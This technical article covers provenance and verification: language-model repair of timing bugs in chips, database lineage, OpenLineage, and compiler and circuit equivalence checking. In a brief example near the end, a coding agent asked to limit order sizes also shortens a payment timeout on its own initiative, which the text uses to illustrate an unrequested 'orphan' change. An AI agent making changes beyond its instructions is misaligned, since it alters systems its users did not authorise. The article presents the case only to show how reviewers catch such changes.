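Several recent studies have given language models links from a circuit to its design text and measured whether the models repair more faults. *ViTAD* (Lv, Xia and colleagues, 2025) combines timing reports with a graph of the design's signals and their source locations to find the code on a failing path. It then gives a language model that code and repair advice suited to the fault. On a set of 54 timing faults, the share of successful repairs rose from 54% to 71% with GPT-4o and from 58% to 74% with DeepSeek-R1. With general timing knowledge but no path analysis, the shares were only 57% and 61%. The path analysis probably helped, but the full system also chose its advice more carefully, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

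Wang and colleagues tested coding agents based on eight language models on 30 timing tasks. The best, using GPT-5.4, met the timing target after layout in 53.3% of them. Agents that more often failed to connect the timing report to the design text generally solved fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70. This is only a rough indication, since there were eight agents and a language model classified their failures. In one successful run, the report gave a path from `_148_` to `_155_`, and the agent worked out that the path was the carry logic of an accumulator and rewrote that logic. Other agents made plausible edits that didn't shorten the path.

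More information about the circuit isn't always better. *GRODE-RTL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 faults that made circuits calculate wrong values. Each faulty line was at least 50 lines from the declaration of the register where the error first appeared, and the researchers gave the models that register's name. Their program finds the gates that feed the register within one clock cycle and uses source attributes to turn them into a short, ordered list of Verilog lines. Three language models repaired an average of 61.1% of the faults with this list, compared with 40.0% when they searched the text themselves.

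In a further test, one of the models made 18 repairs when given an unordered list of the relevant lines, 16 when given a much longer graph of the connections, and 16 when given a random selection of lines. For one fault, the model never attempted an edit with the 27,871-character graph, but with a 2,968-character version it found a constant that should have been 150 instead of 151. The difference of two repairs could easily be due to chance, though, and Zhou and colleagues did not include the long graph in their repeated runs. In those runs, the ordered and unordered lists did about equally well with two of the three models, and both did better than searching the text with all three. There is therefore stronger evidence that source links help than there is for any particular way of presenting them.

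## How databases and data pipelines record where a result came from

Compilers and chip design tools start from text, so a trace link can end at a line number. A data pipeline's result also depends on the rows in its input tables. If a report shows the wrong sales total for York, the query may be correct and a single row in the orders table wrong. The reviewer then needs a link from the total to that row. Database researchers call such links provenance or lineage. The question "Where did this come from?" is ambiguous for a query result, and researchers have given it several exact meanings.

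### One query, three kinds of provenance

Suppose the web shop has a table of products and a table of orders. The labels on the left are only for referring to the rows.

| `products` | name | supplier |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | desk | Oakline |
| p2 | shelf | Oakline |
| p3 | lamp | Brightco |

| `orders` | product | billed_to | sent_to |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | desk | York | York |
| o2 | shelf | Leeds | York |
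| o3 | lamp | Leeds | Leeds |

The shop wants to list the cities where each supplier's products have customers. A city counts if the bill or the parcel goes there:

```sql
SELECT p.supplier, o.billed_to AS city
FROM orders o JOIN products p ON o.product = p.name
UNION
SELECT p.supplier, o.sent_to
FROM orders o JOIN products p ON o.product = p.name
```

Each half of the query matches every order to its product. `UNION` then combines the two lists and removes duplicates. The result has three rows: (Oakline, York), (Oakline, Leeds) and (Brightco, Leeds).

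Where-provenance is the set of cells that the query copied a value from. In the row for Oakline and York, "York" comes from the `sent_to` cell of o2 and both city cells of o1, and "Oakline" comes from the `supplier` cells of p1 and p2. If "York" were misspelt, the cells it came from would be the ones to correct. The query needed the product names to match orders, but it didn't copy them into the result, so they aren't in the where-provenance.

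Why-provenance lists sets of input rows, called witnesses, that are each enough to produce the output row. Here, o1 and p1 are enough, and so are o2 and p2, so the why-provenance is {{o1, p1}, {o2, p2}}. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) introduced both notions in *Why and Where*. An older definition of lineage merges the witnesses into one set, {o1, o2, p1, p2}, which no longer shows that either pair is enough by itself. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) point out in *Provenance in Databases* that a complete list of witnesses could be enormous, since adding an irrelevant row such as o3 to a witness gives another witness. Why-provenance therefore includes only a smaller set of witnesses that a program can calculate efficiently from the query and the data.

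How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write it as a polynomial, with multiplication for rows that the query joins and addition for alternative ways of getting the same result. For Oakline and York it is:

*2·o1·p1 + o2·p2*

The 2 is there because the query derives the row from o1 and p1 twice, once through the billing city and once through the delivery city. The why-provenance would be the same if the query had derived the row from them only once.

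### Calculating with the polynomial

To count the derivations, the reviewer replaces every label with 1:

*2·1·1 + 1·1 = 3*

The query would return three copies of this row if it used `UNION ALL`, which keeps duplicates. An analyst who counted each copy as a separate order would report three orders instead of two. The polynomial also shows which order she counted twice.

Now suppose the shop withdraws p1 because Oakline never made the desk. To find out whether the output row survives, the reviewer reads multiplication as "and" and addition as "or", and replaces each label with true if the input row is still there and false if it isn't:

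*(true and false) or (true and false) or (true and true) = true*

The row stays in the result because o2 and p2 still support it. If a customer also cancelled o2, every alternative would be false and the row would disappear. She can work this out without rerunning the query. But if the shop added a new row with the desk's real supplier, she would have to rerun it, because the polynomial covers only the rows in the original run.

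Green and colleagues proved that evaluating the polynomial gives the same answer as running the query on tables with those values attached, as long as the query only filters rows, selects columns, joins tables and takes unions. In their example, two output rows both depend on the input rows r and s, so a plain list of contributing rows would be the same for both, but one has the polynomial 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs. If someone stops trusting s, only the row with 2r² + rs remains in the result, because the query can derive it from r alone.

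These polynomials don't cover queries that exclude rows. If the shop lists the customers who are not on a blocklist, each result depends partly on a row being absent from the blocklist. Under the older definition of lineage, the result's sources are the customer's own row and the entire blocklist. The sources of a total are all the rows in its group. Both answers are defensible, but they don't help much in finding one wrong row.

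Two queries that always return the same results can also have different provenance. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, two tables about travel agencies and their tours both contain the agency's name. Selecting the name from one table rather than the other doesn't change the result, but it changes the where-provenance. How-provenance can also change, for instance if someone adds a redundant join. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) lists this sensitivity and ambiguity among the problems with many of the proposed definitions. Minimal witnesses, which contain no smaller witness, stay the same for the joins and filters that Cheney and colleagues discuss. So if a colleague tidies up a query and the provenance record changes, that change alone doesn't show a reviewer that the results have changed.

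### Describing a whole run with PROV

Most pipelines have many steps, often in different systems, and these systems need a common way to describe what happened. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards organisation W3C, provides one. It describes a run in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the word is much broader here than in "coding agent". Researchers have since extended PROV to AI agents.

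Suppose a scheduling program runs the city query every night on behalf of an analyst named Mara. For one night, the PROV record would contain these relations:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| run of 3 June | used | orders table as of 3 June |
| run of 3 June | used | products table as of 3 June |
| city list of 3 June | was generated by | run of 3 June |
| city list of 3 June | was derived from | orders table as of 3 June |
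| city list of 3 June | was derived from | products table as of 3 June |
| run of 3 June | was associated with | scheduling program |
| scheduling program | acted on behalf of | Mara |

The dates matter because the orders table changes every day, and a link to the table alone wouldn't show which rows the run had read. The association between the run and the scheduling program can also name a plan, which is the set of steps the agent was meant to follow. Here the plan is the text of the query. Plans are entities too, so the record can link to the exact version of the query and its history.

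The table has separate rows for "used" and "was derived from" because an activity can use something without its output being derived from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but most people wouldn't say the painting was derived from that paint. Similarly, the nightly run might load a table of exchange rates and then ignore it. PROV has a relation for derivation but no rule for deciding when it holds, so whoever creates the record has to determine that some other way.

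### Tables, columns and rows

A provenance record can link whole tables, columns or individual rows. For Oakline and York, the three levels look like this:

| Level | Recorded source |
|---|---|
| Table | `orders` and `products` |
| Column | supplier from `products.supplier`; city from `orders.billed_to` and `orders.sent_to`; `orders.product` and `products.name` used for matching |
| Row | o1 with p1, or o2 with p2 |

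Links between tables or columns are the same for every row of the result, and a program can usually find them by reading the query. Links between rows depend on the data. The database can record them while the query runs or reconstruct them when somebody needs them. Cheney and colleagues call the first approach eager and the second lazy. The lazy approach adds no work during the run, but it needs the original input. If the shop overwrites its orders table every night, nobody can reconstruct the links behind last week's figures.

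In *Smoke*, Psallidas and Wu (2018) measured how much the eager approach slows queries. They built a database engine that writes the links in the same code that processes the rows and reuses data structures the query already needs. For example, to group rows, the engine builds a table showing which group each row belongs to, and that table can also serve as the start of the provenance record. Recording the links slowed four queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, by at most 22%.

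In a separate test of grouping alone, recording the links slowed the engine more, by about 70% on average. This fell to about 30% when the engine knew the size of each group beforehand and could reserve enough space. When Psallidas and Wu instead sent every link to a separate storage system, the query became up to 250 times slower. They ran these tests on a laptop, with an engine that kept all its data in memory and used one processor thread, so the percentages may not hold for other databases. But the gap between 70% and 250 times suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on how a system stores the links. The links also take up space, which can be a sizeable fraction of the input's size when a cluster of machines processes a large dataset.

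With the links stored, finding the source rows of a result usually took about a millisecond, up to 100,000 times faster than searching the input again. As with requirements, the links also work forwards, so if the shop discovered that p1 was wrong, it could find every result that depends on it. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) uses both directions to audit how organisations share data with each other, and notes that neither works if the provenance contains errors.

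### What OpenLineage records in practice

Many companies collect provenance through OpenLineage, an open standard for reporting what a data job read, what it wrote and when it ran. Tools such as Spark, which processes data on clusters, and Airflow, which schedules jobs, can send these reports automatically. Programs that read the reports have traditionally assumed that every input of a job feeds every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, describes a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D, with A feeding only C and B feeding only D. A program making that assumption would infer four links, two of them false. A job with 20 inputs and 20 outputs could have 400 inferred links and only 20 real ones. W3C warns against this mistake with its example of the unused paint.

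The release of 1 September 2026 added a way to record the actual links between sources and outputs. Under OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, a job can name the sources of each output separately, and programs that read the record should then not infer any others. A database view, a stored query with no job of its own, can now be linked to its tables too, according to OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet*. Without explicit links, programs should look for column links, and if there are none, they fall back on the old assumption. Obuchowski and colleagues expect the transition to take years, so reviewers will have to check whether a link was stated or assumed.

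OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* divides column links into direct and indirect. In the shop's query, the output column `supplier` depends directly on `products.supplier`, because the query copies its values. It depends indirectly on `orders.product`, which only determines which rows match. The Spark integration finds these links by reading Spark's query plan, and OpenLineage's *Column-Level Lineage* states that this is on by default. An indirect link usually applies to every output column, since a filter or a join affects whole rows. In the older format, which was still the Spark integration's default in version 1.50, the indirect links are repeated for each output column, so almost every column appears to come from almost every other. OpenLineage recommends a setting that lists them once for the whole table.

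OpenLineage's most detailed links are between columns rather than rows, so they can't show which order caused a wrong total. They can also be incomplete. *1.53.0* (2026), OpenLineage's notes for its September release, lists fixes for tables that had been missing from the records, such as those that a query read only inside a join condition. It also lists a fix for tables that Spark had only read but that were recorded as written.

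In a debugger, a wrong source line usually does more harm than a missing one. For an auditor tracing where customers' addresses went, a missing link is usually worse than a false one, because she can investigate a false link and rule it out but has no reason to look at a table whose link is missing.

### When a step is an opaque program

All of this relies on knowing what each step does. The rules for a join or a filter are public, but a pipeline may also include a purchased program, a web service or a long script that nobody at the company understands. Suppose the shop sends 10,000 orders to such a program and gets back one number. Any of the orders could have affected it, so an accurate record has to list all 10,000 as possible sources. That doesn't narrow the reviewer's search, because she already knew which file went into the program.

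A single fact about the program can improve the record. For example, if its supplier guarantees that it processes each row separately and keeps the rows in order, the tenth output row can depend only on the tenth input row. *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (Cui and Widom, 2003) describes methods that use such properties where they are available and still work where they aren't. If the guarantee is false, for instance because the program compares each row with the previous one, the record will leave out a real source.

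For common library functions, someone could work out the links once and reuse them. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) considers getting the links from a language model and checking them with other capture methods. In early experiments, GPT-3.5 gave correct links for single functions but couldn't follow them from one function to the next. That model is several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about current models, but the links would still need checking.

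#### Watching the program run

Another approach is to instrument the program, which means adding instructions that record what it does with its data. *Supporting fine-grained database lineage tracking*, a dissertation from Purdue University, does this to the binary code, so it can trace programs whose source text isn't available. A simple tracker gives each input value a tag and passes the tags along. When the program adds two values, for example, the sum gets the tags of both. Here is a function where this goes wrong:

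```python
def delivery_price(order, customer):
    price = order.weight * 3
    if customer.is_member:
        price = 0
    return price
```

The tracker follows values that the program copies or calculates with, but misses values that only decide which instructions run. An ordinary customer's price has the tag of the order's weight, but a member's price is a constant zero and has no tag, even though the customer's record is the reason it is zero.

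The tracker could also add the tags from every condition to whatever the condition affects, which would give the member's price the right source. But many programs begin by checking the whole file and stop if any row is malformed. Every later result depends on that check, so every result would again have all 10,000 rows as sources. The tracker's builder has to choose which conditions count, and the reviewer needs to know that choice before she treats a row missing from the listed sources as irrelevant.

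#### Removing inputs and running it again

A reviewer who can't see inside the program may still be able to run it. Suppose it receives five delivery times, of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 hours, and returns their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. Teoh, Gulzar and Kim (2020) use the standard deviation to show what's wrong with treating a step as a black box. All the values really do contribute to it, but someone investigating a suspiciously high result wants the few that lie far from the average. She can find them by leaving out one row at a time:

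| Row left out | Standard deviation (hours) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0 |
| 9 | 21.5 |
| Either 10 | 21.7 |
| 11 | 21.8 |
| 60 | 0.7 |

Removing any row changes the result, so a record of which rows matter would still list all five. The size of the change is more informative. Removing the 60-hour delivery almost eliminates the spread, so she now has one row to check. This took six runs for five rows and would take 10,001 for 10,000 rows, which may be too many if the program is slow or the web service charges for each call.

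Leaving out rows one at a time can also miss the cause. If the program returned the longest delivery time and two deliveries tied for longest at 60 hours, removing either one would leave the answer at 60, so no row would appear to matter. The same problem arose with Oakline and York, where either of two witnesses was enough. Testing every combination of rows would reveal the cause, but 20 rows already have more than a million combinations.

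A faster method is to keep removing rows, in large batches at first, as long as the result remains. For the longest delivery time, she would be left with a single 60-hour row. That row is a witness, although she wouldn't learn from the search that there was another. For the standard deviation, she would first have to decide what should remain, such as a standard deviation above 15. The search would then end with the 60-hour delivery and one of the others, since a single value has no spread.

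These tests require a program that always gives the same answer for the same input. Each run must also be harmless, which rules out a step that charges credit cards. Even then, the results apply only to the inputs tested. For example, a program might ignore the customer's postcode in all of this month's orders but use it for the first order from abroad.

#### Language models as pipeline steps

Companies now also use language models as steps in data pipelines, for example to extract the reason for each complaint from customers' e-mails. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) lists three reasons the models' output is hard to trace: the questions and the data can be ambiguous, nobody can read a model's inner workings as they would a query, and every extra call costs money. According to the paper, earlier methods mostly rank pieces of the input text by apparent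 relevance, using measures such as similarity in meaning or the model's own word probabilities.

A passage with a high relevance score is not necessarily a witness, meaning an input that is enough to produce the result. To test whether it is one, a reviewer could give the model only that passage and see whether the answer stays the same. She should also try it with no passage. If a complaint is about a late parcel and the model still answers "late delivery", it may be defaulting to the most common reason, and she would have learned nothing about the e-mail from the first test. Models can also give different answers to the same input, so she would have to repeat both tests several times before trusting the difference between them.

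## Checking that the output means the same as the source

A complete provenance record could show every order behind York's sales total without showing whether the query added them up correctly. To check that, a reviewer has to compare what the output does with what the source specifies. Compiler developers and chip designers do this with an equivalence check, a mechanical test of whether the output and source behave the same. The check works whichever tool produced the output, even if the tool kept no links to the source.

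### Equivalence and refinement

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result for every input:

*for every input x, output(x) = source(x)*

That is more than a test can show, since a test covers only the inputs somebody chose. But it is too strict for compilers, because a source program can allow several results. Berger, Mada and colleagues give the example of a function that returns a value from uninitialised memory. It might return 1 on one run and 2 on the next. A compiler may replace it with a function that always returns 1, which isn't equivalent but never does anything the original couldn't have done. Compiler developers therefore check for refinement, which means that every behaviour of the output is one the source allows:

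*behaviours(output) ⊆ behaviours(source)*

Some operations in C, such as division by zero, have undefined behaviour, meaning that the language puts no limits on what the program may do. The set on the right then contains everything, so any output is a refinement. LLVM also has a milder form called poison. It marks a result as meaningless, for example when an addition overflows although the compiler had marked it as one that never would. Poison becomes undefined behaviour only if the program relies on it, say to choose a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, distinguish three cases for each input:

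| What the source does | What the output may do |
|---|---|
| has undefined behaviour | anything |
| returns poison | return poison or any value, without undefined behaviour |
| returns an ordinary value | return the same value, without undefined behaviour |

### Two rewrites

Compilers often replace a multiplication by two with a shift, which moves every bit one place to the left. Doubling the unsigned 8-bit number 200, or 11001000 in binary, gives 400, which doesn't fit into 8 bits, so the processor keeps 400 − 256 = 144. Shifting gives 10010000, which is also 144. The results match for every input because each bit is worth twice as much one place further left, and both operations drop the bit that no longer fits. A compiler could therefore replace either operation with the other.

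LLVM has had a special value, undef, for things like uninitialised memory, and it may differ each time the program reads it. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (*Alive2*, 2021) point out that if *x* is undef, *x* + *x* can be odd, while doubling *x* with a shift always gives an even number. A compiler may therefore turn *x* + *x* into a shift, which removes some possible results, but it may not turn the shift into *x* + *x*, which adds some. LLVM's developers have since deprecated undef.

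The second rewrite replaces the comparison `(x + 1) > x` with "true". If `x` is a signed 32-bit integer holding its largest value, 2,147,483,647, adding 1 on an ordinary processor wraps around to −2,147,483,648, and the comparison would be false. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so "true" is an allowed result even there. The same rewrite would be a bug for unsigned integers, because C requires them to wrap around. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found that compilers of the time made the rewrite for signed integers while also calculating the largest integer plus one as the smallest.

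A programmer might have written that comparison to detect overflow, and a refinement check would still pass after the compiler removed it. Yang and colleagues mention a real case in Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code in a sandbox. A routine cleanup of its C code introduced an undefined shift, and the compiler then turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that did nothing.

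### Proving the compiler or checking each run

One way to guarantee refinement is to prove once that a compiler's output refines its source for every program it accepts. CompCert, a compiler for almost all of C, comes with such a proof. Its developers wrote the proof in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. This approach requires developers to build the compiler and the proof together. Lopes and colleagues considered that impractical for LLVM, which had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021.

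The alternative to proving a compiler correct is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998. A separate program, the validator, compares one source with the output of one run and tries to prove refinement for that pair. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), the first demonstration covered a single program translated from the language Signal to C. George Necula applied the idea to GCC's optimisations in 2000. The validator doesn't use the compiler's code, so the compiler can be unproved, secret or frequently changed. But every run needs its own check, which may end without an answer.

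The two approaches can also be combined. CompCert's register allocator decides which values go in which processor registers, and since 2013 it has relied on a check of its result after each run.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues looked for compiler bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Csmith's programs avoid C's 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and don't depend on choices the language leaves open, so all the compilers they compared should have produced the same result. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one differed, they suspected the compiler in the minority. They would have missed a mistake that all the compilers made, but they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

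"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers rated 25 of theirs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC shipped with one Ubuntu release compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 was the larger. Even with optimisation turned off, 23 of the LLVM and GCC bugs appeared. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests raised line coverage only from 75.1% to 75.6%, so many of the bugs were probably in code that the existing tests already ran.

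CompCert did far better. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no bugs in its optimiser, where most of the GCC bugs were. It found six wrong-code bugs in the front end, which the proof didn't yet cover. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert generated numbers that were too large, and the assembler, the next tool in the pipeline, rejected them. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports.

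In March 2026, CompCert's developers announced that it had been qualified for a flight computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reports in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* that this was the first time that using a compiler could earn certification credit for critical avionics software. The credit counts toward the requirement to show that properties of the source still hold in the machine code. It is evidence that certifiers now accept a compiler proof in place of some checking of individual programs.

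### What Alive2 found in LLVM

Alive2, a validator for LLVM, takes a function before and after optimisation and translates both versions into logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for an input on which the optimised version does something the original doesn't allow. If the solver finds one, Alive2 shows it to the developer as a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such input exists, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!"

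Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, about 36,000 of which cover the optimisations they wanted to check. It reported 121 violations of refinement, although 15 of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that fail with any outside tool. They reported 47 new bugs, and 28 had been fixed by publication. LLVM's developers had already been running these tests, which rarely failed. A typical test compares the optimised code with the text its author expected, so incorrect code passes if the author expected it.

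In one bug, LLVM regrouped the sum of four 8-bit numbers from ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* to (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) but kept the flags indicating that none of the additions would overflow. With *a* = *c* = 100 and *b* = *d* = −100, the original's running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all within the 8-bit range of −128 to 127. The new version starts with 100 + 100 = 200, which overflows and gives poison. The developers fixed the bug by dropping the flags, so the additions wrap around and still end at 0.

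*Alive2 Part 2*, a blog post on the project, gives a separate count of 95 bugs in the tests, 25 of which would disappear if undef were removed. Berger and colleagues extended the method to the last stage of compilation, for ARM's 64-bit processors. Their program translates the machine instructions back into a form that Alive2 can compare with the original. In one example, a function adds 1 to any number below 777 and returns other numbers unchanged. LLVM compiled it to three instructions, and Alive2 proved them correct. On other functions, the method found 15 miscompilations.

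Alive2 is much less successful at proving that whole programs are correct. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 pairs of functions that optimisation had changed. Added up over the five programs, the results were:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Refinement proved, within the loop limit | 5,364 |
| Refinement violated | 84 |
| Solver ran out of time | 5,472 |
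| Solver ran out of memory | 462 |
| Function used an unsupported feature | 12,840 |

Alive2 validated about 22% of the pairs with a one-minute limit on each solver query. Raising the limit to five minutes added less than 5% to the number proved correct. Alive2 also copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times and checks only the runs that finish within those copies, so its proofs don't cover longer runs. In a test on 36 known LLVM bugs, it found 29. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop, one involved an infinite loop, and five depended on an assumption about how function calls change memory.

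### Proofs written by language models

A proof assistant doesn't have these limits, because a proof by induction can cover any number of loop iterations. Writing such proofs used to take experts too long for routine use. Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, generates the outline of a proof for the proof assistant Lean and leaves gaps for a language model, GPT-5.5, to fill. Lean's small core program checks the finished proof, so the model's mistakes don't endanger the result.

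The researchers tested Trivet on 148 changes based on real LLVM optimisations, half of them wrong, and it settled 147. It proved all 30 of the correct loop-free changes with fixed integer sizes, while Alive2 proved 20 of them in the two hours allowed for each. The comparison favours Trivet somewhat, since the researchers chose 15 of those 30 because Alive2 couldn't settle them in ten seconds. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the other 15, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. Trivet also handles only integer operations and a simple kind of loop, so it can't yet replace Alive2 for whole programs.

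Validation also works when a language model is the translator. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had a GPT-6 model translate 519 short C programs into Rust, then compiled both versions to LLVM's internal language. AI agents tried to prove in Rocq that each Rust version refined its C version. They succeeded for 486 programs, found counterexamples for 26, and failed for 7 because of unsupported features. A check took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average.

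Only three of the 26 counterexamples were real errors. In one, the C program stored the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so for a string of 2³² + 3 characters it recorded a length of 3 and processed three characters. The Rust version also recorded 3, but it went through the whole string and crashed. Random testing would be very unlikely to try a string that long. The other 23 were false alarms. In those, the C program had undefined behaviour, but compiling it to LLVM's language gave it a definite result, and the check then required the Rust version to match that result even though C does not require it.

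The programs averaged 13 lines, so the high success rate is weak evidence about large ones. For a 312-line image library, the agents needed 12.6 hours to prove the function that reads files and 7 hours for the one that writes them.

### Comparing two circuits

Chip designers check after synthesis that the netlist is equivalent to the design text. Suppose the text specifies that an output *y* equals *d1* if *s* is 1 and *d0* otherwise. The netlist calculates it from gates:

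*y′ = (s and d1) or (not s and d0)*

The checker joins the two outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 only if its inputs differ:

*m = y xor y′*

Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. A solver then looks for values of *s*, *d0* and *d1* that make *m* equal 1. None exist here, so the circuits are equivalent. If synthesis had lost the "not", the solver could return *s* = 0 and *d0* = 1, for which the text gives 1 and the netlist gives 0. With several outputs, the checker combines all the exclusive-or results with an "or" and looks for inputs that make the result 1.

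Real circuits also have registers, so results depend on earlier clock ticks. The checker matches each register in the text with one in the netlist, then compares only the logic between registers. Synopsys' *What is Equivalence Checking* explains that it does this separately for each compare point, such as a register or an output. For the adder in the chip design example, one comparison would cover the logic that feeds `total_reg[15]`. If matched registers start with the same values, and the logic always gives them the same next values, they stay equal at every later tick.

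Matching is harder when synthesis has renamed or changed the registers. Feng and Abraham (2021), in *Formal Equivalence Checking*, describe registers that hold the opposite value in the netlist, or that synthesis has duplicated. An engineer can tell the checker about such changes, and synthesis programs can write guidance files that record many of them. Nobody has to take a suggested match on trust. If the checker pairs the wrong registers, their next values will normally differ for some input and the comparison will fail. If synthesis has moved registers to different points in the logic, there may be no matching pairs, and the engineer may need a sequential checker, which compares behaviour over several ticks.

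The four 16-bit inputs of that adder have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, far too many to try one at a time. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes how current checkers work. They simulate both circuits on some inputs to find internal points that seem to agree, prove these equal one pair at a time, and use the results to simplify the miter. Heavy optimisation leaves fewer such points, and arithmetic circuits are hard for solvers because they contain many exclusive-or gates. In *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reorganised both circuits together before passing them to a solver. The widely used solver CaDiCaL then settled 1,723 of their test cases instead of 1,530.

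Equivalence of circuits also has a direction, because a netlist can settle a value that the source text leaves open. In an example from Feng and Abraham, the text gives an output for three of the four combinations of two input bits. Synthesis may choose either value for the fourth but must choose one, so two netlists can both match the text and still differ.

After layout, engineers must check that the shapes on the chip still form the same circuit. The University of Cambridge's *Boolean Equivalence Checker* notes that they commonly extract a netlist from the masks, the patterns used to manufacture the chip, and check that netlist. In a layout-versus-schematic comparison, a program identifies the transistors and wires from the shapes and compares their connections with those in the intended netlist. If two wires touch by accident, the extracted netlist has one wire where the intended netlist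 has two. The comparison is structural, so it can reject a layout that behaves correctly but uses different transistors.

### Ways to pass and still be wrong

A checker can return "equivalent" for circuits that differ, and Feng and Abraham report that this has happened in real designs. The tool may have a bug, or an engineer may have set a false constraint. Constraints limit the check to some inputs, such as those where a certain pin is 1. If the pin can also be 0, the checker hasn't compared the circuits for those inputs. Engineers also mark some blocks as black boxes, often because the checker can't handle them. The checker compares the signals going into these blocks but not what is inside them.

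Solvers have bugs too. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six in Z3, the solver it uses, that could produce wrong answers. Proof assistants reduce this risk, since only a small core has to be correct, but a proof still depends on the formal descriptions of both languages. LLVM's written rules were unclear about how its "select" instruction, which picks one of two values, should treat poison. The rules had at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. Each part could be correct under its own reading, but together they miscompiled real programs. Lopes and colleagues had to get the developers to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which optimisations were wrong.

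None of these methods checks whether the source is right. A correct compiler would preserve the "at least 100" mistake in the web shop's order check. Requiring equivalence can even preserve mistakes that a good programmer would fix. In the long-string example, a Rust version that processed the whole string correctly would also have failed the check if its result differed from the C version's. A coding agent's work is also hard to check this way, because an instruction like "reject orders above 100 units" is in English and has no formal set of behaviours to compare the code against.

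### Finding the fault after a failed check

In the compiler example, a faulty pass turned `weight * 3` into a multiplication by 5 but still linked the result to the correct source line. An equivalence check would catch this error even if the compiler had discarded every line number, so a reviewer with a reliable checker doesn't need trace links to check correctness. But the checker might report only that a weight of 1 gives 5 instead of 3. In a large function, the link to line 2 would then save her from having to search for the cause.

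Checking after every pass also makes a fault easier to find, because the pass responsible is the one just before the first failed check. To save time, Lopes and colleagues checked passes in groups for three of their five programs. This made faults harder to locate and carried a small risk that a later pass would hide an earlier mistake by accidentally correcting it. For circuits, Feng and Abraham suggest first comparing which inputs feed the two versions of a failed compare point. A difference in those inputs is a major warning sign, and the counterexample's values can give further hints.

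Links can also help the checker. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* describes a validator that uses the compiler's debug information to match places and variables in the source with those in the machine code. Lopes and colleagues point out that these hints don't have to be correct, because the validator checks them. A wrong line number that would mislead someone using a debugger might make the proof fail here, but it couldn't make a wrong translation pass. If the solver runs out of time, the reviewer gets neither a proof nor a counterexample, and has to go back to running tests and reading the linked code.

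## Accounting for everything in the output

An equivalence check can rule out extra behaviour only in what it compares, and it can't work from an instruction in English. A reviewer can still take each piece of the output and look for something in the source that accounts for it. The most developed rules for doing this come from aircraft software.

### Orphans and unmet sources

In a requirements matrix, an output item with an empty column is an orphan, and a source item with an empty row is unmet. Write S for the set of source items, O for the set of output items and L for the set of links, where a pair (s, o) in L means that s accounts for o:

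*orphans = { o in O : no s in S has (s, o) in L }*

*unmet sources = { s in S : no o in O has (s, o) in L }*

For the agent's change to the web shop, which limited the size of orders and also shortened the payment timeout, they are:

```
S = {limit}
O = {check, test, timeout}
L = {(limit, check), (limit, test)}

orphans       = {timeout}
unmet sources = {}
```

The change does everything the instruction asked for, but it contains an orphan, the timeout. If the instruction had also asked for a log of refused orders and the agent had forgotten it, the log would be an unmet source. Adding the log would clear the list of unmet sources, but the timeout would still be the only orphan.

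Both lists depend on what a link means and on the size of the items. If links recorded only origin, the timeout would have a source and would no longer be an orphan. If O listed whole files and the timeout were in `orders.py`, the requested check would account for the whole file, including the timeout.

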